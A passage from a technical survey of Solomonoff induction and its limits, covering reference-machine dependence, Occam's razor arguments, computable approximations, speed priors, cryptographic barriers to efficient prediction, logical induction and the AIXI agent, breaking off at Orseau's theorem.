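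The error of normalised M on a bit is the probability it gives to the wrong value. If a *k*-bit program recognises the pattern, the sum of squared errors over the fixed bits is at most a constant times *k*⁴2²ᵏ, so the errors tend to zero. But for *k* = 20, this bound is about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ times the constant. If a 20-bit program instead computes the whole sequence, the sum of the unsquared errors is at most about 14 plus a constant. Bauwens and Kuznetsov do not know whether a polynomial bound is possible for general patterns.

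The proof of the bound uses a game that Mikhail Andreev and Akim Kumok had introduced. Alice gradually raises the probabilities of a semimeasure, as a program approximating M from below would do. Bob responds by raising the probabilities of his own semimeasure, B. He tries to give strings that follow the pattern so much probability that, along any sequence that follows it, the probability Alice gives to violations is small in comparison. If a program can carry out a winning strategy for Bob, then B is on Levin's list, and M is at least 2^(−K)B up to a constant factor, where K is the complexity of the pattern. M's errors can therefore exceed those in the game by a factor of up to 2^K, which is why the bound contains an exponential.

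The sum of the unsquared errors has no fixed upper bound. For the pattern "every second bit is 0", there are arbitrarily long strings on which the sum is at least a constant times log *N*/(log log *N*)², where *N* is the length. This lower bound grows extremely slowly. With base-2 logarithms and a constant of 1, it is about 1.1 for a million bits and only about 10 for 2¹⁰²⁴ bits.

Someone who guesses each bit at random using M's probabilities makes an expected number of mistakes equal to the sum of M's errors, so that number has no fixed limit across all sequences with this pattern. But someone who always guesses the likelier bit is wrong only when M's error is at least 1/2. Each such mistake adds at least 1/4 to the sum of squared errors, which is finite, so the number of mistakes is finite too.

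Labels are easier to predict than general patterns. For the earlier example of black-and-white and colour films, Bauwens and Kuznetsov prove an error bound that depends on the classifier and not on how complex the films are, provided the classifier runs within a fixed computable time limit. For a *k*-bit classifier, the sum of squared errors over the labels is at most a constant times *k*³(log *k*)⁴, whatever the inputs. For *k* = 20, this is about 2.8 million before multiplying by the constant, which depends on the time limit and could be large.

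The improvement comes from the halving idea used earlier for wrong guesses. General patterns may differ in which bits are fixed, but any two classifiers that fit the labels so far put the next label in the same position. This makes a majority vote among the candidates possible, and each wrong majority eliminates at least half of them. The proof sorts the possible sequences into *k* groups on this basis and applies the game to each.

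Even for labels, M's unsquared errors can add up without limit. For some input sequences, this happens even with the simplest classifier, which labels every input 0. This is partly because M treats the inputs as something to predict. A variant called online algorithmic probability takes the inputs as given and predicts only the labels, and its total error for a given classifier stays below a constant.

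### Building an odd reference machine

The third kind of failure can occur on the simplest data. We can build a universal machine V from an ordinary one, U. If V's input begins with 0, V prints a million zeros and then ones forever. If it begins with 1, V runs the rest as a program for U. V is universal because it can run any program for U with one extra bit. But the odd hypothesis that the data will switch from 0 to 1 after exactly a million bits has a 1-bit program on V.

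Suppose that M, the mixture for U, gives a million zeros a probability of 1/1,024. The mixture for V starts with half its weight on the odd hypothesis, which predicts a million zeros and then a 1, and half on M. After a million zeros, the odd hypothesis has 1,024/1,025 of the weight, so V's mixture gives the next bit a 99.9% chance of being 1, even though the data contain no sign of a change.

V's mixture loses only about one bit on the million zeros before the switch, while M loses ten. If the next bit is 0 after all, V's mixture loses ten bits at that step, which brings its total loss to one bit more than M's. The 0 also rules out the odd hypothesis, so from then on V's mixture makes exactly the same forecasts as M.

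A more elaborate machine can cause many such errors. It reads its input ten bits at a time. If the first block is anything except ten 1s, the machine prints zeros until the millionth bit and then ones. If the first block is ten 1s, the machine reads the second block and applies the same rule, but with the switch after two million bits. It begins to imitate U only after reading a hundred blocks of ten 1s. On a sequence of zeros, this machine's mixture makes a hundred wrong predictions with about 99.9% confidence, one every million bits. The total log loss from these errors is about 1,000 bits, which is the length of the code for imitating U, so every theorem still holds.

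The number of blocks has no upper limit. The constant factor between two mixtures can also be arbitrarily large, depending on the choice of machines. For any string, there is a machine that prints it from a 1-bit program and so gives it a probability of at least 1/2, while the mixture for an ordinary machine might give it 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰ or less.

With probability 1, on data from a computable source, the predictions of any two universal mixtures converge to the source's and so to each other. On other sequences, such as α, their predictions may never converge to each other. Take M″ = 0.99 × fair coin + 0.01 × M. M never assigns a higher probability to an initial segment of α than the coin does, so M″ never gives a 0 in α a probability above 0.506. At a quarter of the steps, the next bit of α is a 0, and Hutter and Muchnik's M′ gives it a probability of at least 0.667. M′ and M″ are both universal mixtures,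 and by the result of Wood and colleagues, both correspond to universal machines.

### The search for a natural machine

The philosopher Nelson Goodman raised a similar difficulty in the 1950s. He defined "grue" to cover green things examined before a certain date and blue things not examined before then. All emeralds examined so far are both green and grue, but the two descriptions predict different colors for emeralds examined after that date. "Green" looks simpler to English speakers, but in a language with "grue" as a basic word, "green" would need the longer definition. Similarly, the choice of reference machine in Solomonoff induction affects which hypotheses have short descriptions.

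Rathmanner and Hutter answer that natural machines do not contain odd hypotheses, and that any two natural machines can imitate each other with short programs. If these programs are at most 1,000 bits long, the total losses of the two mixtures differ by at most 1,000 bits. This bound is about one ten-millionth of a bit per symbol on a gigabyte of data, but it provides no constraint on a hundred observations. The answer also needs a definition of "natural" that doesn't depend on an already chosen machine.

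Markus Müller tried to supply one in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (2010), starting from the idea that unnatural machines should be hard to imitate. V fits this description because a U program that imitates V must include a description of the odd sequence, while V needs one extra bit to imitate U. Müller imagined a machine reading random bits until they made it imitate another machine, which would then read random bits in turn, and so on. If each machine appeared a definite share of the time in the long run, those shares would rank machines by naturalness, regardless of the starting machine.

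Müller proved that no such shares exist when all computers are allowed. A reversible program that relabels outputs can be applied to every machine. If one machine imitates another after reading certain bits, the relabelled version of the first imitates the relabelled version of the second after the same bits. Because of this symmetry, the process must give a machine and its relabelled versions equal shares. There are infinitely many of these versions, and infinitely many equal positive shares cannot add up to 1. Müller took the result to suggest that every other attempt to remove the dependence would also fail, though he found that restricting the class of computers can help in some cases.

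Hutter instead suggests treating everything already known as the start of the sequence, which would settle much of the disagreement between machines before the prediction that matters. This works against V, because evidence would soon contradict its odd hypothesis. It fails against a machine that has a short program for all the past data followed by nonsense. But somebody would need the data in advance to build that machine, so requiring the machine to be fixed before seeing any data gives some protection.

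Solomonoff came to see the choice of machine as useful. A forecaster who knows something about a subject can choose a machine on which the plausible hypotheses have short programs, just as a Bayesian chooses a prior. On this view, two people with different machines start from different opinions. This is coherent, but it gives up the claim that M is the one objective prior. The choice matters more for an agent whose actions determine what it observes, because a bad choice may keep the agent from ever collecting the evidence that would correct it.

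### Whether the theorem supports Occam's razor

Advocates often present Solomonoff's theorem as a justification of Occam's razor. Sterkenburg's *Solomonoff Prediction and Occam's Razor* (2016) reconstructs the argument in two steps. First, M favours simple hypotheses, because it gives greater weight to shorter programs. Second, M converges to the truth whenever the source is computable. So a method that favours simplicity is reliable, which seems to be a reason to favour simplicity.

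Sterkenburg objects that dominance needs only positive weights, so the second step does not depend on the first. Suppose a million hypotheses had weights ranging from 2⁻¹ to 2⁻⁴⁰, and the order of those weights were reversed so that the most complicated hypothesis got the largest. No bound would change by more than 39 bits, and the mixture would still converge on the same sources. Sterkenburg concludes that the substantive assumption is computability, not simplicity.

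Hutter and Muchnik's D gives his case some further support. It converges on random sequences where every universal mixture can fail, even though it weights each measure by its position in an arbitrary list rather than by the length of its shortest program.

Defenders of Occam's razor can point to the speed of learning. A larger weight on the true hypothesis gives a smaller bound, so a mixture that favours short programs has the best guarantees when the truth is simple. Levin also showed that no other lower semicomputable weights can exceed 2⁻ᴷ by more than a constant factor. In that sense the usual weights are close to the best possible for every hypothesis at once, and reversing the order can help the complicated hypotheses only by a bounded factor.

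But V's weights satisfy Levin's condition too, so Levin's theorem applies to V exactly as it does to U, even though V's shortest program prints a million zeros followed by ones. The mathematics therefore supports a preference for hypotheses that are short in some programming language. Scientists use the razor to prefer hypotheses that people would recognise as simple, and connecting the two preferences still requires an independent reason to choose one machine over another.

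### Neth's dilemma

The philosopher Sven Neth argued in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) that two standard defenses of Solomonoff's method conflict, because computable approximations of M do not always converge with one another. Advocates answer the complaint that M depends on the machine by saying that different versions of M converge as data accumulate, and they answer the complaint that M is uncomputable by saying that people can use computable approximations.

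The first answer relies on dominance. Once normalisation has removed the missing probability, any two versions of M give positive probability to the same events, which is the condition in Blackwell and Dubins's theorem. Each user can therefore be certain, according to their own version, that the other's forecasts will approach theirs. Computable predictors need not meet this condition, and Putnam's construction shows how they can fail to meet it.

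For example, Putnam's construction defeats Laplace's rule with the sequence 101010... . A second forecaster could start with half its weight on Laplace's rule and half on that sequence. After ten bits, Laplace's rule has assigned the data a probability of about 0.00036, so the alternating pattern has 99.96% of the second forecaster's weight. The second forecaster then gives the next 1 a probability of 0.9998, while Laplace's rule gives it 1/2. The two forecasts never converge, because Laplace's rule returns to 1/2 after every complete pair.

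More sophisticated predictors than Laplace's rule have the same difficulty. Suppose one person approximates M by averaging over all the predictors that answer within some time limit. This average is computable, so Putnam's construction yields a computable sequence on which it never assigns the actual next bit a probability above 1/2. A second person with a longer time limit can include the program for that sequence and will learn to predict it perfectly. Both are approximating the same M, perhaps on the same machine, but their forecasts for this sequence will stay nearly 1/2 or more apart forever.

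One response is to accept that M is uncomputable and treat it as an ideal standard, like a perfectly rational reasoner. Its versions do converge with one another in the required sense, but this doesn't help people who can only use approximations, whose disagreements may be permanent. A subjective Bayesian can accept that too, since subjective Bayesianism doesn't guarantee that people with different priors will agree about everything. Neth's argument still counts against anyone who recommends Solomonoff induction because it is both objective and usable in practice.

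A more technical response is to agree on a class of hypotheses before choosing the weights. The class might contain every predictor that answers within a time limit proportional to some power of the length of the data. A program can list these predictors by timing each one and substituting a forecast of 1/2 whenever it is too slow. Any mixture that gives them all positive, computable weights is itself computable. Two such mixtures give positive probability to the same events, whatever machines their weights come from, so they converge with each other in Blackwell and Dubins's sense.

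This answers both complaints for people who have agreed on the class, but it does not determine which class to choose. Putnam's construction still produces a computable sequence that the mixture cannot learn but a mixture over a larger class could.

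## 2006–2026: Guarantees when computing time is limited

A practical predictor has to give its forecast after a finite calculation, which M cannot do. A program can approximate from below the probability M assigns to a string, but M's forecasts are ratios of these probabilities, and Jan Leike and Marcus Hutter proved in 2015 that the forecasts are only limit-computable. This means a program can produce guesses that eventually settle on the forecast, but the guesses may rise and fall on the way, and nobody can be sure when they have settled.

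Suppose that after an hour's search, only two programs are known to reproduce the data, a 20-bit one that prints a 1 next and a 22-bit one that prints a 0. The estimated probability of a 1 is then 0.8. If an 18-bit program that prints a 0 is found the next day, the estimate falls to 0.19. A 17-bit program that prints a 1 might finish a century later and raise it to 0.68.

Sterkenburg gives a short proof that no program can approximate M's forecasts from below. Suppose one could. On the sequence 1111..., M's probability for another 1 must eventually exceed 1/2. An approximation from below never decreases, so a program could find a point where the probability exceeds 1/2. There it adds a 0 to the sequence and goes back to adding 1s. If the 1s then continued forever, the sequence would still be computable, so M's probability for a 1 must eventually exceed 1/2 again. The program finds such a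 point, adds another 0, and repeats the process.

The result is a computable sequence with infinitely many 0s, and M gives each of them a probability below 1/2. This contradicts the convergence theorem. The argument does not apply to limit-computable forecasts, because an estimate above 1/2 may later turn out to be wrong.

### Limiting program length and running time

The simplest way to make the mixture computable is to include only programs of at most *l* bits and give each one at most *t* steps to produce a forecast. A program that does not finish in time counts as forecasting 1/2. Each program keeps its usual weight.

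Every predictor that meets both limits has a weight of at least 2⁻ˡ. By the usual log-loss bound, the truncated mixture's loss is therefore at most *l* bits more than that of any such predictor, whatever the data. If one of the listed predictors gives the true probabilities, the earlier convergence proof also applies, and for *l* = 100 the expected sum of squared errors is at most 34.7.

The problem is that a single forecast can take about 2ˡ × *t* steps, because there may be almost 2ˡ programs to run. The table is based on a limit of a million steps per program and a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second, roughly the speed of the fastest supercomputers.

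| Maximum program length in bits | Maximum regret in bits | Time for one forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | a millionth of a second |
| 40 | 40 | 1.1 seconds |
| 60 | 60 | 13 days |
| 80 | 80 | 38,000 years |
| 100 | 100 | 40 billion years |

The last row requires about 1.3 × 10³⁶ steps, which would take nearly three times the age of the universe. Yet 100 bits is only about a dozen characters of text, and the infant's predictor in the earlier example had 600 million bits. Adding a single bit to the length limit doubles the computation, just as doubling the time limit does.

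Because the truncated mixture is computable, Putnam's construction produces a sequence that the mixture fails to predict, however large the limits are. The program for this sequence can be short, since it needs only instructions for running the mixture and the values of *l* and *t*, which might take a few thousand bits in all. If *l* is a billion, the program is well within the length limit, but the mixture excludes it because computing each bit takes about 2ˡ × *t* steps, which exceeds the time limit.

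Sterkenburg points out that any computable predictor counts as a truncated version of M on some reference machine, because one can design the machine so that the only programs within the limits imitate that predictor. Calling a method an approximation to Solomonoff induction therefore conveys little unless the machine and the limits are fixed. Once they are fixed, the regret bound is informative, but it covers only the predictors that the machine can run within those limits.

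An approximation that isn't a truncated mixture could also be close to M on average, but Li and Teng show that it may still predict individual sources poorly. If the Kullback–Leibler divergence from M to the approximation is η, the total error on a source μ can be as large as η × 2^K(μ), up to a constant factor. M gives μ a weight of only about 2^(−K(μ)), so large errors on μ may have little effect on the average. For η = 0.001, and ignoring the constant, the error could be about 1 for a 10-bit source and over a million for a 30-bit source.

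### Legg's theorems on computable predictors

A cleverer design might avoid some of the exhaustive search, but it could not be both simple and powerful in general. Shane Legg's *Is There an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* (2006) proved that a computable predictor that learns every computable sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least about *n*. Learning a sequence here means guessing every bit correctly from some point on.

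The proof uses Putnam's construction. Given a predictor with a *k*-bit program, the construction produces a sequence on which every guess is wrong. The program for this sequence is only a constant number of bits longer than *k*. If the predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to *n*, this sequence must be more complex than *n*, so *k* cannot be much smaller than *n*.

Legg also showed that a predictor of about *n* bits, plus a term that grows like log *n*, is enough. Let *h* be the number of programs of at most *n* bits that keep printing forever. The predictor contains the value of *h*, which takes up most of its length. To predict the next bit, it runs all programs of at most *n* bits until *h* of them have printed one more bit than the data contain. It then copies the first of these programs that agrees with the data. Once the data are long enough, programs that stop printing can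 no longer be among the *h*, so each wrong guess permanently eliminates a program. The predictor therefore makes only finitely many mistakes, but no general method can find the value of *h*.

His other main result is related to Gödel's incompleteness theorem. If a formal system of mathematics proves only true statements about predictors, then beyond some value of *n* it cannot prove that any particular predictor learns all sequences of complexity up to *n*, even though such predictors exist.

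If the system could do this for arbitrarily large *n*, a short program could search through all possible proofs until it found one for a chosen *n*, then run the predictor named in that proof. For *n* = 1 million, this program would need only a fixed number of bits plus about 40 to specify *n*. It would be a simple predictor that learned every sequence of complexity up to a million, which the first theorem rules out.

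These theorems cover all sequences up to a given complexity, however slowly their programs run. If each bit must be computed within a fixed, computable time limit, a short program can learn every sequence that meets the limit. It tries candidate programs in order, moving to the next one whenever the current one makes a mistake or exceeds the time limit. The learning program is simple, but its search takes a very long time.

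### Giving slow programs less weight

A method can trade running time against program length instead of imposing a fixed deadline. *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers* (Achille and Soatto, 2025) discusses a universal search method, due to Levin and Solomonoff, for tasks whose solutions a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests. The search divides its time among all programs, giving each a share that halves with every additional bit of length, and checks their outputs. If the best solver has *k* bits and takes T steps, the search takes at most about 2ᵏ × T steps.

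For a 50-bit solver that needs one second, the search could take 36 million years. Solomonoff proposed learning from earlier tasks, so that useful programs could be written more briefly by reusing parts of past solutions. If experience reduced the solver's code to 20 bits, the same search would take at most 12 days. Achille and Soatto prove a general version of this relationship, in which the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the algorithmic information that the past data share with the solution.

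Prediction is harder in this respect because nobody can check a forecast before the next bit arrives. Many programs may fit the past bits but predict different future bits, so the search cannot simply stop at the first program that fits.

Jürgen Schmidhuber applied the same trade-off to prediction in 2002 with his "speed prior". Daniel Filan, Leike and Hutter analysed it in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors* (2016) and proposed a variant in which a *k*-bit program that takes T steps to print a string contributes 2⁻ᵏ/T to the string's probability. Doubling a program's running time therefore halves its contribution, as does adding one bit to its length.

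The loss bound for a deterministic sequence follows as before. If a *k*-bit program prints the first *n* bits in T(*n*) steps, the prior gives them a probability of at least 2⁻ᵏ/T(*n*), so its total log loss is at most

*k* + log₂ T(*n*).

For a 100-bit program that takes *n*² steps, the limit is about 140 bits after a million symbols and 180 bits after a trillion. The loss per symbol still tends to zero, although the total is no longer bounded by a constant. If the program takes 2ⁿ steps, the limit is 100 + *n* bits, which is no better than the guarantee from fair-coin forecasts.

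Filan and colleagues also covered random sources whose probabilities a program can estimate in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the data's length. Their bounds resemble Hutter's, but with a term that grows like log *n* in place of the constant K(μ). They proved that Schmidhuber's original prior predicts deterministic polynomial-time sequences, but left open how well it performs on random sources.

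Being computable does not make the speed prior practical. The general algorithm for the variant takes doubly exponential time, roughly 2^(2ⁿ) steps for data of length n. For data that a polynomial-time program can print, the time falls to exponential.

No polynomial-time algorithm can compute the variant. If one could, Putnam's construction would produce, in polynomial time, a sequence on which every guess was wrong, but the loss bound allows only about log *n* wrong guesses on a sequence produced in polynomial time.

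### Short programs that no efficient predictor can detect

Cryptography suggests that the speed prior's long computing time has a more basic cause than clumsy design. A pseudorandom generator is an efficient program that expands a short random seed into a long string of bits. It is secure if no efficient program can tell its output from coin flips.

Suppose a generator has a 2,000-bit program and a 256-bit seed. Together they describe the whole output in 2,256 bits, so M makes at most about 2,256 wrong guesses, however long the output is. If the forecaster knows the generator, a mixture over the possible seeds makes at most 256 wrong guesses. But there are about 10⁷⁷ seeds, so nobody can calculate this mixture by trying them all.

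No efficient predictor can do noticeably better than chance if the generator is secure. If one could guess 51% of the bits correctly, someone with 100,000 bits of unknown origin could run it on them and count the correct guesses. The expected count would be 51,000 for the generator's output and 50,000 for coin flips. With coin flips, the count typically varies by only about 158, so this test would almost always identify the source correctly, which would contradict the generator's security.

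After a million bits, M has lost at most about 2,256 bits in total, while every efficient predictor has lost close to a million. This argument requires the seed to be random and unavailable to the predictor. For any particular seed, an efficient predictor exists with that seed written into it, but somebody would have to know the seed to build it.

Nobody has proved that secure generators exist. They exist if and only if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert. Proving that one-way functions exist would also prove that P ≠ NP. Much of modern cryptography relies on the existence of one-way functions.

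*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) shows that secure cryptography also rules out a much easier kind of learning. The learner sees labelled examples and has to guess the next label correctly slightly more often than chance. It needs to succeed only on average, when efficient random procedures choose both the examples and the labelling rule. An efficient method that could do this for all such procedures would still break every one-way function.

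The survey adds that this result is compatible with the practical success of machine learning. Practical systems work on data with helpful regularities, and nobody has shown that they can meet such general guarantees. The barrier applies to predicting every source that has a short, fast program, so an efficient predictor may still do well on language or weather.

### Efficient prediction if cryptography fails

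In 1990, Russell Impagliazzo and Levin considered the opposite possibility, that one-way functions do not exist. They replaced M with a time-limited version, in which a universal machine runs for *t* steps on a program of *t* random bits. The function from these bits to the beginning of the machine's output is easy to compute. Without one-way functions, an efficient algorithm can therefore usually invert it, and can even choose almost uniformly among the inputs that produce a given beginning.

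This makes prediction straightforward. The algorithm receives the data so far, finds a random program that would have printed them, and runs that program further to get the next bits. Repeating this many times gives an estimate of the probabilities of the next bits.

However, the method works only on average over data drawn from the time-limited universal distribution. A source with an *s*-bit program may account for only about 2⁻ˢ of that distribution, so the method could fail completely on that source with little effect on its average performance. Li and Teng's result about approximations to M has the same explanation.

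In later analyses, the running time depends on the data's computational depth. This is how many more bits of complexity the data have under the time-limited distribution than when programs may run for any length of time. The sampling procedure's running time is exponential in this depth, which can be as large as a constant times *s*.

Goldberg and colleagues explain a theorem from 2026 that overcomes this difficulty under a stronger assumption. Let Kᵗ(x) be the length of the shortest program that prints x within *t* steps. The theorem assumes that an efficient randomised algorithm, given any string x of *n* bits and any time limit *t*, can return a number between K(x) and Kᵗ(x) + O(log *n*) with probability at least 2/3. The O(log *n*) term allows an error of at most a constant times log *n*. No algorithm can compute K(x) exactly, but the estimate has to be accurate only when K(x) and Kᵗ(x)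 are close.

If the assumption holds, one efficient algorithm can predict every source generated by a randomised program of at most *s* bits that runs within *t* steps. When the source produces one bit at a time, the algorithm's probabilities are within ε of the true ones at all but a fraction δ of positions, averaged over the possible sequences. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in *s*, *t*, 1/ε, 1/δ and the length of the sequence. The sequence must have length at least *s*/(ε⁶δ⁵), up to a constant and logarithmic factors.

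For a 1,000-bit source with ε and δ both equal to 0.1, this is about 10¹⁴ bits. M needs only about 350,000 bits, because by the earlier calculation at most 34,658 of its forecasts are off by more than 0.1, and that is about a tenth of 350,000. No one knows whether an efficient algorithm could come close to M's figure under the same assumption.

The proof divides the sequence into blocks. To predict the current block, the algorithm uses programs that receive all the earlier blocks as input, so a program has to match only the part of the current block seen so far. The depth of the whole sequence is at most about *s*, which averages to about log *t* per block over many blocks. A running time that is exponential in log *t* is polynomial in *t*, so the sampling becomes efficient for most blocks.

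However, the blocks must not be too short. Losing access to the full history as ordinary data reduces accuracy by about log *t* bits per block, which is negligible only when each block contains many symbols. For the source above with a time limit of a million steps, the simplest version of the argument uses about 50 blocks of 20,000 bits each, ignoring constants.

The assumption is false if secure pseudorandom generators exist. An algorithm that estimated compressibility so accurately could distinguish a million pseudorandom bits from a million real coin flips, because its estimate would be a few thousand for the first and near a million for the second. The theorem therefore describes what would be possible in a world without secure cryptography. Goldberg and colleagues say that the exact relationship between the two questions is still unknown.

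### Predicting labels when the inputs are unpredictable

A learner can sometimes predict a useful part of the data even when cryptography makes the rest unpredictable. *Learning with Simulators* (Voitovych, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that receives a series of inputs and guesses each one's label. An unknown polynomial-time process generates the inputs, which may depend on one another in complicated ways. The labels follow a fixed rule from a known class.

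For example, the rule might assign the label 1 to numbers above a hidden cut-off and 0 to the rest. An adversary who controls the inputs and labels can make the learner wrong every time by choosing a number in the middle of the range where the cut-off could still be and giving it the opposite label to the one the learner guessed. Voitovych and colleagues exclude such adversaries by requiring the rule to be fixed before the process generates any inputs.

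They prove that a single algorithm can then learn under every process that a program can sample within a given polynomial time limit. Its share of wrong guesses tends to zero if the class of rules has a bounded VC dimension and the algorithm has a subroutine that finds a rule in the class to fit any given set of labelled examples. The VC dimension is the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way, which is 1 for cut-off rules.

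The algorithm generates artificial input sequences from a time-limited universal distribution. This distribution dominates every process within the time limit, up to a factor that depends on the process's time-bounded complexity, so the algorithm can use the artificial sequences in place of knowledge of the true process. Sampling them is easy, and the algorithm never has to predict how a particular sequence continues.

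Convergence may be extremely slow. One term in the bound on the error rate is roughly C/log₂(N/T), where C measures how far the artificial distribution is from the true process, N is the number of artificial sequences and T is the number of inputs. If C is 20 and we ignore constants, reducing this term to 0.1 would take about 10⁶⁰ artificial sequences per input. Voitovych and colleagues prove that this trade-off is essentially unavoidable for learners that can only draw complete sequences.

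A learner that could also draw continuations of the inputs seen so far would have a much better bound on extra mistakes, proportional to √(*d*T(1 + C)), where *d* is the VC dimension. For cut-off rules, C = 20 and a million inputs, the square root is about 4,600, or less than 0.5% of the inputs, before multiplying by the constant. But one-way functions make it infeasible to draw continuations from the universal distribution. The better bound is available only for processes with more structure, such as certain models of physical systems.

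### Logical induction

The predictors described so far assign probabilities to future observations. A reasoner with limited time is also uncertain about the results of its own unfinished calculations, such as whether the trillionth digit of π is a 7. Bayesian probability theory helps little here, because it requires certainty about everything that follows logically from what one already accepts.

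*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, addressed this problem with an algorithm that assigns probabilities to mathematical statements and revises them every day, while a separate process gradually proves theorems. The probabilities act as prices in a market. A share in a statement pays $1 if the statement turns out to be true, so a probability of 0.7 corresponds to a price of 70 cents.

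The traders in this market are strategies computable in polynomial time. A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay below a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. A logical inductor is a pricing method that no such trader can exploit. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists.

This forces the prices to improve. Suppose that a fast program can list an endless series of true statements, each of which takes a very long time to prove. If the market kept pricing these statements at 50 cents, a trader could buy one share at a time, wait for the proof, collect $1 and buy again. Its gains would have no limit, so the prices must approach $1 as the series goes on, even though the market sets each price long before the proof arrives.

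For pseudorandom facts, the prices approach the observed frequency. If a tenth of some very distant digits of π are 7s, and no efficient trader can find a pattern in them, the probability assigned to each being a 7 tends to 0.1. For each bit from a secure generator, the corresponding forecast is 1/2, the same as any efficient predictor's. M would instead identify the seed and predict the bits almost perfectly.

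This guarantee is weaker than dominance. Dominance limits M's regret relative to each computable predictor, however slow, to a fixed number of bits that holds at every length. The definition of a logical inductor covers only polynomial-time traders and requires their gains to be bounded without specifying the bound, so it gives no date by which the prices must be accurate. If proofs take a long time to arrive, a trader's money stays tied up and the prices can stay wrong for many more days.

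A logical inductor also has to run more slowly than the traders it resists. Consider the statement "today's price for this statement is below 50 cents", with a new version for each day. If the market ran in polynomial time, a trader could calculate each day's price and so tell whether that day's version was true. The prices would then have to approach $1 for the true versions and zero for the false ones, which is impossible because the true versions are exactly those priced below 50 cents.

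In fact, the market price approaches 50 cents. Traders cannot profit from this because their trades must vary continuously with the prices, so they cannot switch suddenly from buying to selling at exactly 50 cents. A logical inductor can therefore meet its own standard despite Putnam's argument. It may keep losing about one bit on each of these statements, but no permitted trader can turn those losses into unlimited gains.

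Garrabrant and colleagues consider an infinite list of statements about which the accepted theory implies nothing, and treat their truth values as the bits of an unknown sequence. A logical inductor's probabilities converge to limits that give every finite string at least a fixed fraction of the probability M gives it. These limiting probabilities therefore share M's dominance property, but no program can compute them.

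## 2010–2025: Agents that act on the universal predictor

The bounds on mistakes and losses do not cover choices that affect the data. A robot that turns left, for example, sees different things from one that turns right. Hutter extended Solomonoff's method to such cases in *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* (2000). His theoretical agent, AIXI, uses a universal mixture to predict the results of its possible actions and chooses the plan with the highest expected reward. Hutter argued that it was the most intelligent unbiased agent possible. Work since 2010 has shown that much of the predictor's guarantee does not apply to the agent.

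### The AIXI formula

The agent and its environment take turns. At step *k* the agent chooses an action aₖ, and the environment returns a percept eₖ, which consists of an observation and a numerical reward rₖ. The agent's lifetime is *m* steps. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, defines AIXI's action at step *k* as

aₖ = arg max Σ max Σ ... max Σ (rₖ + ... + rₘ) × ξ(e₁...eₘ | a₁...aₘ)

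ξ(e₁...eₘ | a₁...aₘ) = the sum of 2^(−length of q) over all programs q that output e₁...eₘ when given a₁...aₘ

The second line is Solomonoff's sum with actions added as inputs, so each program now describes an environment that responds to the agent. A program must print each percept before it reads the next action, so later actions cannot affect earlier percepts. Programs whose output does not match the percepts so far add nothing to the sum.

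The first line is easiest to read from the right. For each possible future, AIXI adds up the rewards and multiplies the total by the weight of the programs that would produce that future. Each Σ sums over the percepts that could come next, and each max takes the value of the best action at that point. AIXI works backwards to the present, where "arg max" selects the action itself. With two actions and two percepts, looking 20 steps ahead involves about a trillion futures (4²⁰), and each one requires an uncomputable sum over programs.

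The choice of lifetime affects what the agent does. Hutter imagines an agent that can take *l* days of holiday after √*l* consecutive days of work, and gets a reward only on holidays. With a lifetime of 10,100 days, its best plan is to work for 100 days and rest for 10,000. With no end date, it can always gain by working a little longer first, so it postpones the holiday forever and gets no reward. Later papers usually discount distant rewards to keep their sum finite, and rescale the total so that the value of a policy (a rule for choosing actions) lies between 0 and 1.

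AIXI is optimal by definition in the sense that no policy has a higher expected reward under ξ. Legg and Hutter later proposed this expected reward as a measure of intelligence, on which AIXI automatically gets the top score. But the expected reward is an average over many environments, and AIXI could do badly in the actual one.

### Forecasts about actions never taken

Hutter shows, by nearly the same proof as for M, that ξ's forecasts converge to the true probabilities, but only for the percepts that follow the agent's actual actions. A weather forecaster finds out every day whether it rained, but an agent that turns left does not find out what it would have seen on the right.

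For example, suppose an agent has 1,000 pulls on a machine with two levers and considers two hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Weight | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right is a trap | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0, and both levers pay 0 from then on |
| Right is better | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 |

In fact, the right lever is better. The agent can get 500 by always pulling left and expects only 0.1 × 1,000 = 100 from always pulling right, so it pulls left. Both hypotheses predicted the resulting reward of 0.5, so their weights do not change, and the agent makes the same choice every time. It finishes with 500 instead of 1,000, even though its forecasts for the left lever were always right and its total log loss is zero.

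The agent avoids the right lever because it believes that pulling it could cause a permanent loss. Suppose the mistaken hypothesis were only that the right lever always pays 0. With *n* pulls left, trying it once and then using the better lever would have an expected total payoff of 0.55*n* − 0.45, compared with 0.5*n* for never trying it. With more than nine pulls left, the agent would therefore try the right lever and discover its mistake.

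Hutter uses two examples to show why no agent can have guarantees like the predictor's. In one, the agent starts by choosing between two actions. One leads to "heaven", where every reward is 1, and the other to "hell", where every reward is 0, but nothing indicates which is which. Both versions of this environment have short programs, but any deterministic agent gets no reward in one of them.

In the other example, only one of many buttons gives a reward. With a million buttons, specifying the right one takes about 20 bits. A predictor sees the correct answer after a wrong guess, but an agent that presses a wrong button only rules out that button, so it might press almost a million before finding the right one. In general, an agent can make about 2^K(μ) mistakes, even in a deterministic environment, while a predictor of a deterministic sequence makes at most about K(μ).

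### Orseau's theorem

An agent that cannot avoid early mistakes might still learn to act well eventually. *Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) defines two versions of this goal. A policy is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every environment in the class, its value converges to the best value achievable from the agent's current position. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the gap between those values, averaged over time, shrinks to zero, so serious mistakes can recur as long as they become rare enough.

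Hutter had conjectured that AIXI was weakly asymptotically optimal. Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010, and his result applies to every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior over all computable environments.

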